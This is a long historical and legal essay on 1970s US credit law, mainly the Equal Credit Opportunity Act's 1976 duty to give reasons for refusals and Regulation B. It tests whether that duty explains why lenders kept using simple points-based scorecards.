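# US credit law of the 1970s and the persistence of simple credit-scoring models

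## How American lenders chose borrowers, and the claim to be tested

Credit scoring uses a statistical formula to estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan. Most national lenders in the United States have scored applicants since the 1970s. For much of that time, they have given a fixed number of points to each of a short list of facts about the applicant and added up the total. Two federal laws from the 1970s govern what happens when the total is too low. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 regulates the files that credit bureaus keep on people. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids discrimination in lending, and a 1976 amendment also requires lenders to give specific reasons when they turn someone down. Several writers on machine learning claim that this requirement explains why the formulas stayed so simple for so long.

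### Loan officers and credit files before 1970

Before credit scoring, a loan officer read each application and decided whether to lend, a practice usually called judgmental lending. The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) describes officers who relied mainly on experience and their own sense of risk. Because officers differed in both, their decisions were inconsistent and hard for managers to control. The work was also slow and therefore costly.

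Many lenders gave their loan officers rules instead of relying entirely on intuition. Fishelson-Holstine (2004), in *The Role of Credit Scoring in Increasing Homeownership for Underserved Populations*, describes these rules as a series of hurdles. An applicant who failed one was rejected, however strong the rest of the application. Officers also tended to count one weakness several times. Young people are less likely to have been in a job for long or to own a home, so an officer who marked an applicant down for age, job and housing was largely penalizing youth three times. This account comes from a competitor, since Fishelson-Holstine was a vice president of Fair Isaac, which sold credit scoring. The Federal Reserve agrees, at least, that the old method was inconsistent.

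The officer might also have a file from a credit bureau. According to Bellovin's *Case Study*, a set of lecture slides on the 1970 act, bureaus in the mid-nineteenth century mostly collected gossip about the well-to-do, often from their servants, such as whether the household had cut back on dinners and staff or whether anyone gambled. Some of this practice survived into the computer age. Congress's *Public Law 91-508* (1970), which contains the Fair Credit Reporting Act, defines a type of report on a person's character, reputation and "mode of living" based on interviews with neighbours, friends and associates. The same law stopped bureaus, in most cases, from reporting an arrest more than seven years old. A statute is only indirect evidence of practice, but Congress had little reason to regulate reports that bureaus no longer wrote. Until 1970, an applicant who lost a loan over a neighbour's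 remark had no federal right to learn that the report existed.

Other abuses did not depend on a file. Before the *Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (1974), lenders and the federal government frequently and explicitly discriminated against women who applied for loans, according to a note in the teaching archive that reproduces the act.

### The scorecard

*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) traces the statistical alternative to 1941, when Durand studied instalment loans using discriminant analysis, a technique for telling two groups apart by their measured traits. Statistical scoring became a commercial product in 1958. In *What Lenders See* (2012), a history of the firm Bill Fair and Earl Isaac founded, Poon says the firm wrote to fifty of the country's largest consumer lenders and got one reply, from a subsidiary of American Investment, a St.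 Louis finance company. The first two scorecards covered the St. Louis area and Louisiana. By 1969 there were seven, serving about 800 of American Investment's offices.

To make a scorecard, Fair Isaac's analysts went through a lender's old paper files, worked out which facts were associated with repayment and which with default, and turned the results into whole numbers on a card. Each item scored is called a characteristic. The three characteristics in the table come from a sample card that Fair Isaac printed in a 1977 customer newsletter and that Poon reproduces. The applicant is invented.

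| Characteristic | Points on the card | This applicant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years at address | under 3.5: 30; 3.5 to 7.5: 38; 7.5 or more: 42 | 2 years | 30 |
| Bank account | none: 10; savings: 20; checking: 28; both: 34 | checking | 28 |
| Worst credit bureau rating | none bad: 16; no rating: 5; one bad: −13; two or more bad: −40 | one bad | −13 |

The total is 45. Suppose the lender's cut-off, the lowest score it accepts, is 60. This applicant is rejected, but would have scored 74 and passed with a clean bureau record. Compared with the best answer on each line, the applicant lost 29 points for the bad rating, 12 for the short residence and 6 for the missing savings account, so anyone holding the card can see which answer lowered the score most. The card also removes the hurdles of judgmental lending, because good answers can offset a bad one. An applicant with the same bad rating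 but eight years at one address and both kinds of account would score 63 and get the loan.

The full sample card has only eight characteristics because retail clerks with no statistical training or calculating machine had to work out the score, often while the customer waited. They could look up numbers and add them but had trouble multiplying. Former Fair Isaac staff told Poon that the ideal was ten to twelve questions, and one of the analysts she interviewed recalled lenders still scoring by hand in 1990. A similar number also makes statistical sense, according to Fishelson-Holstine, because most of the other available facts either predict repayment unreliably or repeat information the card already scores.

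American Investment was already using a simple scoring model in 1958, eighteen years before the law, so Congress cannot have caused lenders to adopt the design. The law can explain only why it lasted.

Lenders were slow to adopt credit scoring. The Federal Reserve Board dates its wide use among national lenders to the 1970s, and Fishelson-Holstine reports that by the end of that decade 60% of the largest banks and 70% of finance companies scored applicants for at least one type of credit. Its appeal was financial. Fair Isaac, which sold the systems, says its early ones cut delinquencies by as much as 20 to 30% on the same volume of lending, a claim lenders could check against their own books.

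### Three laws and a common error

Scoring therefore spread while Congress was writing the rules on credit refusals. The central term in those rules is adverse action, which means a refusal of credit or certain unfavourable changes to a person's existing credit.

| Enacted | Law | What a refused applicant could now learn |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October 1970 | Fair Credit Reporting Act | That a consumer report (a credit bureau's file on the applicant) played a part, and which bureau supplied it |
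| 28 October 1974 | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Nothing new; the act banned discrimination by sex or marital status |
| 23 March 1976 | Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments | The specific reasons, from 23 March 1977 |

The duty to give reasons dates from Congress's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976), which entitle anyone who suffers an adverse action to a statement of the specific reasons. The 1974 text covered discrimination, definitions, enforcement and damages, but did not require lenders to give reasons. Writers often get this date wrong. American Banker's *CFPB warns consumer lenders on black box algorithms*, for instance, introduces the duty as a requirement of a statute "that became law in 1974", so a reader would naturally conclude that the duty is equally old. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives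 the history correctly.

Some rights to an explanation predate the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the 1970 act, a lender who refused someone because of information from a source other than a bureau had to disclose "the nature of the information" if the applicant asked in writing, so some applicants could learn what kind of fact had counted against them. More importantly, the Federal Reserve's first version of Regulation B, the rules that carry out the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, already contained a statement of reasons before the amendments existed. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Proposed Revision of Regulation B Implementing the 1976 Amendments* (1976) mentions that the existing statement applied only when a lender denied or terminated credit, and that the new one would apply to every adverse action. According to an earlier circular from the Federal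 Reserve Bank of New York (1976), business borrowers could get reasons by written request if the transaction was under $100,000.

Some lenders, then, were explaining refusals under a regulation from about October 1975, when the first act took effect. This puts the starting date about seventeen months earlier than March 1977. The difference hardly affects an argument about decades, but it probably makes any break in lenders' behaviour in March 1977 less sharp.

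### Interpretable and complex models

An interpretable model is one whose calculation a person can follow directly, and the scorecard is the standard example. Modern scorecards usually get their points from logistic regression, a statistical method that weighs each characteristic while allowing for the others, but the score is still the sum of those points. A given value of a characteristic, such as heavy use of available credit, earns the same points whatever else is in the applicant's record (*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, 2026).

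In a complex model, the weight given to one fact can depend on the others. A high card balance may count heavily against someone with a short credit history and three recent loan applications, and hardly at all against someone else. A large set of decision trees does this by running each application through hundreds of short chains of yes-or-no questions and combining the answers. A neural network does it by passing the facts through layers of arithmetic in which every number feeds into many others. Any extra accuracy comes largely from combinations of this kind. Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020) point out in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* that a traditional scorecard cannot capture these combinations once they involve many variables at once.

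The same combinations make refusals harder to explain, because there is no column of points to read. The lender needs a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has run. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* treats directly interpretable models and post hoc explanation as the two main technical routes to transparency, and a lender that must explain a refusal needs one of them.

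"Interpretable" here means that the person at the lender who has to write the letter can follow the calculation. The rules need not make intuitive sense. The 1977 sample card gives 35 points to an applicant with less than a year in the job and 30 to one with between one and four and a half years, and a loan officer would struggle to tell the second applicant why. The rules need not be public either. Fair Isaac advised its customers to keep the point values quiet so that applicants could not adjust their answers, and the Federal Reserve Board describes both scoring and judgmental lending as opaque to outsiders.

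### The claim and its four links

*Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI* (2022) makes the claim bluntly, saying that lenders could hardly meet the American duty to give specific reasons if they used black-box models, so "scorecards are commonly adopted in practice, due to their good explainability." The idea has spread well beyond the credit industry. In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives mortgage assessment as a case where the opacity of AI models is "literally a legal blocker" to using them.

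Other sources are more careful. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) says that the rules add to creditors' caution and may lead them to favour interpretable models, but also notes analysts' arguments that many post hoc methods comply. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency now responsible for Regulation B, wrote in its *Innovation spotlight* that uncertainty over how AI fits the existing framework "may be slowing its adoption". Bücker and colleagues, drawing largely on European rules, argue more broadly that supervisors' demands for transparency keep logistic regression in use and that lenders lose predictive power as a result.

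These are different claims. A ban, an added cost and a fear of the unknown would each hold lenders back, but a ban would do so for as long as the law stood, while fear would fade as regulators explained the law. The claim of an outright ban is already hard to defend, since *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* reports that American creditors have recently begun to use more complex models with the duty still in force. The claim still worth testing is that the duty kept lenders on simple models for years when complex ones were available and would have served them better. This claim has four links, all of which must hold for it to be true.

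1. The law demands reasons. The evidence here is legal: the statutes, Regulation B and the regulator's published commentary on it, together with the enforcement record, which shows what a vague or wrong reason costs a lender in practice. That a demand exists is beyond dispute after 1976. How exact the reasons must be is less clear, and a loose standard would weigh on complex models much less than a strict one.

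2. Simple models supply reasons more cheaply. This calls for formal analysis of how a lender gets from a score to a list of reasons, and for experiments on whether post hoc explanations are accurate and stable. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* cites work from 2020 in which such explanations changed materially after small changes to the input data. If that is typical, the cost of using a complex model includes the risk of sending out a wrong reason.

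3. Complex models would have predicted better. Researchers test this by fitting both kinds of model to the same loan records and comparing their forecasts of default. The same 2026 paper cites a study by Khandani and colleagues, from 2010, in which more flexible methods beat logistic regression on American consumer data. Dates matter a good deal here. A gain that someone measured on a computer in 2010 is no guide to what a lender gave up in 1980, when the final step was a clerk adding a column of figures.

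4. Lenders held back because of the duty. The evidence is what lenders and scoring firms said in the 1970s, which models lenders use now and how they account for the choice, and what happens in countries and lines of business where no such duty applies.

That last link is the hardest to establish, because other pressures also favor simple models. Bücker and colleagues give three reasons for the popularity of logistic regression: auditors know how to read it, it is easy to monitor, and customers can get an explanation of a refusal. Only the third resembles the American duty. A bank might keep its scorecard for its auditors and still truthfully say in a survey that it values being able to explain its decisions. The best way to separate the two motives is to compare lenders that must give reasons with lenders that need not. If the second group uses scorecards just as much, the duty cannot be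 the main reason scorecards persist.

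## What the statutes and Regulation B require

The first step in the claim depends on how much a lender's model must do to meet the legal requirement to give reasons. That depends on the wording of the statutes, Regulation B and the official commentary.

### From the source of the data to the reasons for the decision

The notice required by the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 names the credit bureau, so a rejected applicant can find out what is in the file. Representative Leonor Sullivan, who wanted a stronger law, wrote in comments printed with the committee report on a 1975 House bill that many rejected applicants went to the bureau and found nothing that looked adverse, because the lender had not indicated which item counted against them. Today the lender must also state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain it. These requirements do not restrict the choice of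 model, and a lender could run the file through any formula and comply by sending a short standard form.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 was narrow partly because of how it passed. The Senate attached it to a bank deposit insurance bill, and by Sullivan's account the House never voted separately on its terms. Congress left the detailed rules to the Federal Reserve Board.

The Board's first version of Regulation B went further than Congress had by including a statement of reasons. Sullivan reported that the 1975 draft entitled rejected applicants to a written reason on request. The final version supplied a sample form, and when the Board rewrote the regulation a year later, it proposed to keep the form's text and change only the title, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

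Sullivan still wanted the duty in a statute, so that nobody could successfully challenge the Board's power to impose it. Her amendment failed in committee on an 18-18 tie, and the House sent the bill to the Senate without the duty. The Senate added the duty to the bill, and it became law.

In the final act, Congress extended the ban on discrimination to race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith use of rights under the consumer credit laws. The act also requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the decision is adverse, the lender can send the reasons straight away or tell the applicant how to get them. In the second case, the applicant has 60 days to ask, and the lender then has 30 days to answer. A lender that handled no more than 150 applications in the previous year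 can do all of this orally.

The statement must contain "the specific reasons for the adverse action taken". The Senate's version required only a concise indication of how the applicant fell short of the lender's own standards, and the Senate committee thought a short checklist would be enough. A sample in its report has six boxes, including "time in residence" and "credit references too new", and a seventh marked "other". The conference committee substituted the stricter phrase when it reconciled the House and Senate bills. A loan officer could list an applicant's weak points from the application alone, but the reasons for an action have to come from the process that produced it.

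A lender that breaks these rules owes the applicant compensation for any actual losses, plus punitive damages of up to $10,000. In a class action, the cap on punitive damages is the lesser of $500,000 and 1% of the lender's net worth. The act also protects a lender that relied in good faith on an official interpretation, even if a court later rejects that interpretation. This protection gives the regulator's commentary much of its influence.

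### What Congress wanted the reasons for

Congress wanted lenders to give reasons chiefly as a check on discrimination. The Senate committee argued that a lender who may have to explain a decision is "much less likely to rest it on improper grounds". It also expected that applicants refused because of a short residence or a recent change of job would learn the reason, and that those refused because of a mistake could correct it. The committee thought better-informed borrowers would make the credit market more competitive over time.

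The general counsel of the federal Office of Consumer Affairs wrote, in a memorandum in the White House file on the bill, that the 1970 act's right to learn what a bureau held would mean more to applicants who knew why they had been refused a loan. They could check the relevant entry and dispute it if it was wrong. Sullivan had complained about this gap.

These two purposes require different kinds of reasons. To discourage discrimination, the lender has to state truthfully what drove the decision, and a bare label such as "length of residence" can do that. To learn how to qualify next time, an applicant needs to know how far they fell short and whether a change would have altered the result. Congress did not choose between the two purposes, and the regulators who wrote the detailed rules required the reasons to be true but little more.

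### Age, and the definition of a sound scoring system

Regulation B's most detailed rules on building a scoring system concern age, not the reasons lenders give for denying credit. A ban on age discrimination was awkward for lenders that used scoring, because age predicts repayment well. The House committee printed figures from Montgomery Ward, a large retailer. Accounts two to eight months behind made up 7.95% of balances among customers aged 18 to 24, compared with 1.63% among those aged 65 and over.

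Under a compromise in Congress, a lender may use age in an "empirically derived" credit system that is "demonstrably and statistically sound", as long as an elderly applicant's age never counts against them. The Senate had also wanted to let such systems use public assistance income, but the conference committee dropped that provision.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB, took over the regulation in 2011, and its definition is in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011). A credit scoring system evaluates applicants mechanically, using key attributes of the applicant and aspects of the transaction. To qualify as empirically derived and statistically sound, it must meet four conditions:

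1. Its data come from a comparison of creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants who applied within a reasonable preceding period.
2. Its purpose is to evaluate creditworthiness in line with the lender's legitimate business interests, such as holding down bad debts and operating costs.
3. Its developers built and validated it by accepted statistical principles and methods.
4. The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it as needed to keep its predictive power.

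A lender can buy such a system or build one from other lenders' records, but it must validate the system on its own data once it has enough.

A qualifying system can use age only within narrow limits. Regulation B counts applicants as elderly from the age of 62, and the system must give them at least as many points for age as the best-scoring younger group. If a scorecard gives its highest age score to people aged 55 to 60, for instance, a 65-year-old must get at least as many points. Age is also the only protected characteristic the system can use, according to the *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*.

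A system that fails one of the four conditions is still lawful, but Regulation B treats it as a judgmental system. The lender can then consider age only to assess something else relevant to repayment, such as how soon a pension will replace an applicant's salary. A lender that does not use age could ignore the conditions and still score its applicants.

The conditions do not rule out complex models, though a definition the Board proposed in July 1976 might have. It described an empirically derived system as one that scored applicants by assigning points to their answers to key questions. That describes a scorecard, and a neural network would fit it badly. The current definition does not mention points. A large set of decision trees can meet it if the lender fits the trees to repayment records and tests them on records it held back.

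Periodic revalidation does not, in principle, prevent a lender from using a complex model. The CFPB suggests checking the delinquency rate in each band of scores, or whether recent applicants still resemble those on whom the lender validated the system. A lender can do both checks without examining how the model works internally. A complex model may need them more often if its predictions lose accuracy faster, which would add to the lender's running costs.

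If anything, these provisions favoured formulas over loan officers. A lender could give points for age only if it had the statistics to justify them. The Senate committee refused to extend this permission to any numerical system that merely pooled the opinions of a lender's staff.

### What counts as a specific reason

The rules on reasons matter more to the claim than the rules on age. A notice must be specific and give the principal reasons for the adverse action. These rules remain in force in December 2026. The CFPB's (2026) changes to Regulation B that year concerned disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special-purpose credit programs.

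The table applies the regulation and its commentary to some possible wordings.

| Wording on the notice | Acceptable? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "You did not reach our qualifying score" | No | It identifies no factor |
| "You did not meet our internal standards" | No | It identifies no factor |
| "We used a credit report" | No | It meets the 1970 act's duty but gives no reason |
| "Insufficient credit references", from a lender that considers only bank references | No | The factor was bank references |
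| "Length of residence" | Yes, if it was a principal reason | The lender need not add "too short" |
| "Age of automobile" | Yes, if it was a principal reason | The link with repayment need not be obvious |

Regulation B does not allow a lender using a scorecard to explain a denial by saying only that the applicant's total score was too low, even though that is the most accurate short explanation. The lender must identify the characteristics that produced the score. A lender that could read only the final output of a complex model would have no lawful explanation to put in the denial letter.

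The reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. Regulation B's sample form lists about two dozen reasons, including "length of employment" and "limited credit experience", but a lender whose system scored something else must write that in rather than tick the closest match. This rule matters more as lenders use new kinds of data, and the CFPB later relied on it in its circulars on algorithms.

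The CFPB sets no maximum number of reasons a lender may give, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender still cannot leave out a principal reason because it is embarrassing or hard to understand. The law does not require any one method of choosing the principal reasons. The commentary describes two acceptable methods, both of which compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average, and allows any other method that gives substantially similar results.

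Many lenders combine a score with a loan officer's review. When they refuse an applicant, the reasons they give must come from the stage the applicant failed, whether that was the score or the review. If the score was inconclusive and the officer then refused the loan, the reasons must come from both. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that fact.

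Business borrowers have weaker rights. A company with annual revenue above $1 million gets written reasons only if it asks for them in writing.

The most permissive rule is that a lender need not describe how or why a factor hurt the applicant. The applicant on the 1977 sample card lost the most points for a bad bureau rating and a short residence. A notice that listed "delinquent credit obligations" and "length of residence" would probably comply. Regulation B would not make the lender reveal the total, the cut-off or the points lost on each line. The applicant might reasonably decide to stay at the same address for a few years and apply again, without knowing that seven and a half years there would raise the total only from 45 to 57, still short of the cut-off of 60.

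A notice can mislead applicants if it names a factor without saying which way it counted. The same sample card gave someone with two years in a job fewer points than someone hired last month. The lender could write only "length of employment" on the notice, and most people would conclude that they had not been in the job long enough, when a shorter time would have earned them more points. The notice would correctly identify the factor but would do little for the educational purpose Congress had in mind.

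### The score disclosures of 2003 and 2010

Two later laws added a second list of factors, which explains a credit score rather than a lender's decision. The Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act of 2003 amended the 1970 act to let people request their score from a credit bureau. The bureau must also supply the range of possible scores, the score's date and source, and up to four key factors that lowered it. If the number of recent credit inquiries was a key factor, the bureau must list it, even as a fifth factor. Mortgage lenders that use a score must give similar information to people who apply for home loans, including those they approve.

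Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a lender that uses a credit score in taking adverse action, such as refusing credit, must now disclose the score and its key factors even if the applicant doesn't request them. The Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2011) revised the sample notices so that a single letter could satisfy both the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

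The principal reasons and the key factors listed in that letter can differ. Suppose a lender refuses a car loan mainly because the applicant's income is too low for the amount, after also considering a middling bureau score. The principal reason is income, which bureau scores generally leave out. The key factors behind the score might be heavy use of credit cards and a short credit history. The lender must give the applicant both lists, and the commentary is explicit that key factors do not satisfy the duty to give reasons. An applicant could easily be unsure which list explains the refusal.

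The 2003 act is stricter than Regulation B in one respect. Congress defined key factors as the elements that lowered a particular person's score, listed in order of their effect on it. Regulation B requires the lender to give the principal reasons but does not specify that the lender must rank them. To comply with the 2003 act, whoever produces a score needs some measure of how much each factor changed each person's score. For a complex model, different methods of calculating this can give different rankings.

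Neither law can explain why lenders kept scorecards in the 1980s and 1990s. At most, they added to the cost of changing models afterwards.

### Whether these rules require a simple model

Both acts and Regulation B set rules for what lenders must disclose, but none of them bans any type of model. The commentary applies the regulation to all methods of credit evaluation, whether a lender relies on judgment or a scoring system. The 2003 definition of a credit score is also broad, covering a value from any "statistical tool or modeling system" that lenders use to predict credit behaviour.

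The strongest legal argument for the claim rests on the word "principal", which neither the act nor the regulation defines. When factors interact, it can be unclear which of them were principal. Suppose a lender using a complex model refuses people who have a high card balance, a short credit history and three recent loan applications, but accepts anyone with only two of the three. Each fact was necessary for the refusal, so the lender could sensibly list all three. But if the decision depended on dozens of such combinations, the lender would have to choose which factors to list, and the law offers little guidance on how to do so.

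The two methods in the commentary do not solve this problem, because both start from the applicant's score on each factor, and a complex model may have no such scores until someone devises a way to assign them. The commentary allows other methods if their results are substantially similar, but that is an odd test for a model to which neither original method applies directly.

Selbst and Barocas (2018) support a more permissive reading in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, a law review article on what explanations of algorithms can achieve. They distinguish two problems that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if nobody can describe its rules sensibly. It is nonintuitive if someone can describe the rules but cannot satisfactorily explain why the model has them. An applicant who learns that the age of their car counted against them faces the second problem.

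Selbst and Barocas argue that the American credit statutes deal almost entirely with inscrutability. A notice gives the factors behind one decision, but not the lender's general rule or a justification for using those factors. They conclude that existing techniques for explaining machine learning could allow a complex model to comply. They doubt that compliance would show whether the decision had a defensible basis, so they would also want lenders to document how and why they built the model as they did.

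That reading fits the text well, since a regulator that accepts "age of automobile" without further comment is plainly not asking for a model that makes sense to the public. The reading also weakens the claim, because a lender has to identify only a few factors and does not have to describe the interactions that make a complex model hard to follow.

The law accepts brief reasons, but they must be the right ones, and a lender with a complex model has to establish that before stating them. How hard this is depends on how well post hoc explanation methods work, which is a technical question that the legal texts cannot settle.

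The good-faith defence probably made lenders more cautious as well. A lender that uses a scorecard and one of the two methods in the commentary follows an official interpretation, and the act protects it from damages for doing so. A lender with a complex model would have to persuade a court or an examiner that its own method gives substantially similar results. It might well succeed, but it would take a legal risk that a competitor with a scorecard could avoid, and a cautious legal department could object to the model on that ground alone.

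## What lenders, scoring firms and Congress said in the 1970s

Hearings and trade articles from the period, along with later recollections, are the best sources on whether any cautious legal department objected to a complex model in 1976. Poon covers most of this material in a chapter on credit scoring in the debates over the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Poon focuses there on the ban on discrimination and deliberately leaves out the duty to give reasons, so evidence on that duty has to come mainly from other sources.

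Nearly everyone who explained scoring to Congress either used it or sold it. Fair Isaac, which had no commercial competitor until 1974, did not testify at the hearings on the act. Its customers did, and they described scoring in such similar terms that Poon treats their testimony as the firm's own. Agreement among these witnesses is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Their forecasts of the harm a law would do are the least reliable, because they wanted to stop the law. Their admissions are more reliable, and so are their descriptions of systems that a regulator could inspect.

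### The commission of 1972

The debate began when the National Commission on Consumer Finance endorsed scoring in its 1972 report. Congress had set up the commission in 1968 to study the lending industry. In Poon's summary, the commission reasoned that lenders who turn away good customers out of prejudice lose money, and competitors take those customers, so more competition would do more good than a list of prohibitions. Scoring would help because lenders could use their own records to show that a characteristic predicted repayment. The commission thought statistical discrimination as acceptable in consumer credit "as it is in underwriting insurance".

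The endorsement came largely from the commission's professional staff. Five of its six political appointees dissented from parts of the report, and one complained that many of the findings were really the staff's. The commission also did not want a law requiring scoring, because small lenders could not afford it. It had paid for a Purdue University study that tried and failed to build a scoring system for low-income borrowers. The researcher concluded that many of the questions on a standard application form were irrelevant to these borrowers.

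An internal Fair Isaac history, quoted by Poon, also gives 1972 as roughly the year when attitudes to scoring became noticeably more positive. That was two years before the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and four years before Congress enacted the duty to give reasons, so the laws may have sped up lenders' acceptance of scoring, but they did not start it.

### Montgomery Ward's 26 scorecards

Legislators were more suspicious of statistics. Representative Sullivan said the 1974 act required lenders to look at the individual and not at "statistics of loss experience among a class of debtors". The US Commission on Civil Rights told Congress that lenders should not use statistical findings at all to assess applicants. If Congress had followed that advice, it would have outlawed scoring.

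Most of the abuses that angered legislators were cruder than scoring. A spokesman for two associations of retired people brought letters from members whom lenders had refused because of their age. One Chicago bank told a customer who had turned 63 to stop writing cheques against a credit line. A Mr Brown of New Jersey had $50,000 in securities, a retirement income of over $14,000 and no debts except $50 owed to Texaco. MasterCharge invited him to apply for a card and then turned him down. He believed the word "retirement" had outweighed everything else in his application.

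Montgomery Ward told Congress that this mistake could not happen under its own system. The retailer had worked with Fair Isaac since 1960 and sold $3.62 billion of goods in 1974, about half of it on credit. Richard Cremer, its assistant corporate credit manager, appeared before a House subcommittee in April 1975 and a Senate subcommittee that July. He described 26 scorecards covering different parts of the country. Each used about 12 characteristics, and no single characteristic could get an applicant accepted or rejected.

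A characteristic received points only if it separated good accounts from bad ones. A paper from the company gave two invented examples. If homeowners hold 90% of good accounts and only 20% of bad ones, home ownership separates the two well. If men hold 60% of both, sex is useless. Ward's wanted Congress to let the choice of characteristics depend only on the data.

Cremer also told the senators that the smallest of the systems allowed three-quarters of a million combinations of answers, the largest allowed 124 billion, and all 26 together allowed about half a trillion. These figures make the scorecards sound far more complex than they were. Twelve questions with eight or nine possible answers each produce roughly 124 billion combinations, but scoring an applicant still only requires adding up 12 numbers.

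With a separate scorecard for each region, Ward's could give home ownership more points in one place than in another, which no single scorecard can do. A Dallas bank had also found a need for separate cards. One of its senior vice presidents was amazed that the scorecard for the bank's credit card did not distinguish good customers from bad ones on another of its credit lines. Lenders that wanted more accuracy in the early 1970s bought more scorecards, and they were doing so before any federal rule required them to explain a refusal.

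Scorecards add up points because they came from discriminant analysis, the statistical method that Durand used in 1941 and Fair Isaac used originally. This method finds the weighted sum of an applicant's traits that best separates good borrowers from bad ones, and a scorecard converts the weights into points. Fair Isaac had settled on that form well before Congress required lenders to give reasons for denying credit.

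Congress did not give Ward's the exemption it wanted. It banned the protected characteristics from scoring systems as well as from loan officers' decisions, though it allowed limited use of age. Before the 1976 amendments, a member of the Federal Reserve Board had told Congress that a system giving extra points to married applicants probably broke the 1974 act. These rules changed which information a scorecard could use, but not how it combined that information.

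### Points for race at Household Finance

At the same hearings, Sheldon Feldman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, gave an example of scoring without such rules. He described a large finance company whose system gave different points to different races. A white applicant might receive seven points, an applicant of Spanish origin four and a black applicant none. Senator Proxmire called it shocking.

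The company, Household Finance, replied by letter. It admitted that it had briefly used a guide with different points for race, but called it an experiment by an outside firm, which Poon identifies as Fair Isaac. It said it had dropped the guide voluntarily in 1970, before the Justice Department began investigating. Household had good reason to play the episode down, so its admission is convincing, but its claim to have dropped the guide voluntarily deserves some doubt.

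Robert Sanderson, who worked on the project for Fair Isaac, gave Poon a more flattering version in 2004. A Household executive had insisted that, other things being equal, black customers repaid less reliably. Earl Isaac proposed a test, and the firm built scorecards with and without race. The results were the same, and Household conceded. Sanderson acknowledged that race did predict repayment when nothing else was known, but it added almost nothing once the scorecard included the other facts. He also acknowledged that Fair Isaac used to include factors such as race in its models.

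Poon points out that the test was flawed because Household had repayment records only for people it had accepted. It could not tell how the applicants it rejected would have repaid. If its staff had been harsher on black applicants, the few they accepted would have been unusually safe borrowers, and the two groups would have repaid alike for that reason.

The seven, the four and the zero matter to the history of scoring mainly because somebody had written them down. Feldman could explain to the subcommittee that they meant a lender might accept one of two otherwise identical applicants and refuse the other because of race. A loan officer who privately marked down black applicants would have left no such table.

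### A formula that a regulator could check

Lenders' lawyers quickly saw the value of a written formula. In 1976 the American Bankers Association's magazine, *Banking*, ran an article on scoring by Roland Brandel, a lawyer in private practice. Its editors advised any bank that made many consumer loans without point scoring to start using it "fast, and well". Brandel warned that both traditional subjective evaluation and scoring systems that had not been designed scientifically exposed banks to costly lawsuits.

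Fair Isaac's sales staff were making the same argument. In testimony to a House subcommittee, *Keeping Score on Credit Scores*, Fortney (2010) recalls first meeting them in 1977 as a lawyer for J. C. Penney, then one of the country's largest credit card issuers. They offered scoring as a way to comply with the amended act as well as to predict risk, and had to win over some very sceptical credit managers. Sanderson told Poon that the act "turned out to be a real benefit to Fair Isaac". It had forced reluctant lenders to adopt scoring, because a scorecard let them show that their decisions were consistent.

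The legal argument for scoring rested largely on disparate impact, the unequal effect of a neutral rule on a protected group. Courts had developed the idea in employment cases, where a plaintiff could win without proving that the employer intended to discriminate. Hsia (1978), in *Credit Scoring and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, examined how scoring would fare under the act. Hsia was a lawyer on the Federal Reserve Board's staff, and in an earlier article had set out three steps for a credit case:

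1. The applicant shows that a lending practice falls more heavily on a protected group.
2. The lender shows that the practice is genuinely related to creditworthiness.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve the lender equally well.

A lender with a scorecard had an advantage at the second step because it kept records of who had repaid and could test each characteristic against them. A lender that relied on its officers' judgment would have had to assemble such evidence after someone sued. Hsia thought a lender could measure both repayment and the accuracy of its predictions much more precisely than an employer could measure job performance. But Hsia also concluded that almost everything about how the act applied to scoring remained unsettled, so buying a scorecard did not make a lender immune.

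From 1982, Fortney directed the Federal Trade Commission's Division of Credit Practices. She recalls that scoring greatly helped enforcement because her staff could examine the criteria a lender had actually applied. With judgmental lending, they had to work out what had happened from general guidelines.

These sources are less independent than they seem. Hsia learned about scoring partly from Fair Isaac, whose offices he visited in June 1977. Sanderson's employer sold scorecards, and by 2010 Fortney was a partner in a law firm that advised the credit industry. But the people who bought, sold and policed scoring all give the same practical explanation, and the Household case shows why it makes sense. Sanderson's remark is also slightly awkward for Fair Isaac, which would presumably have preferred to credit its sales to its product's accuracy. The ban on discrimination probably helped to sell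 scorecards.

It is impossible to say how much it helped, because there is no figure from before the act to compare with later estimates. Bill Fair told a Senate subcommittee in 1979 that lenders used scoring in some 20 to 30% of the tens of millions of credit decisions they made each year. His estimate suggests that loan officers still made most decisions three years after the 1976 amendments, even though most of the largest banks and finance companies were by then scoring applicants for at least one type of credit.

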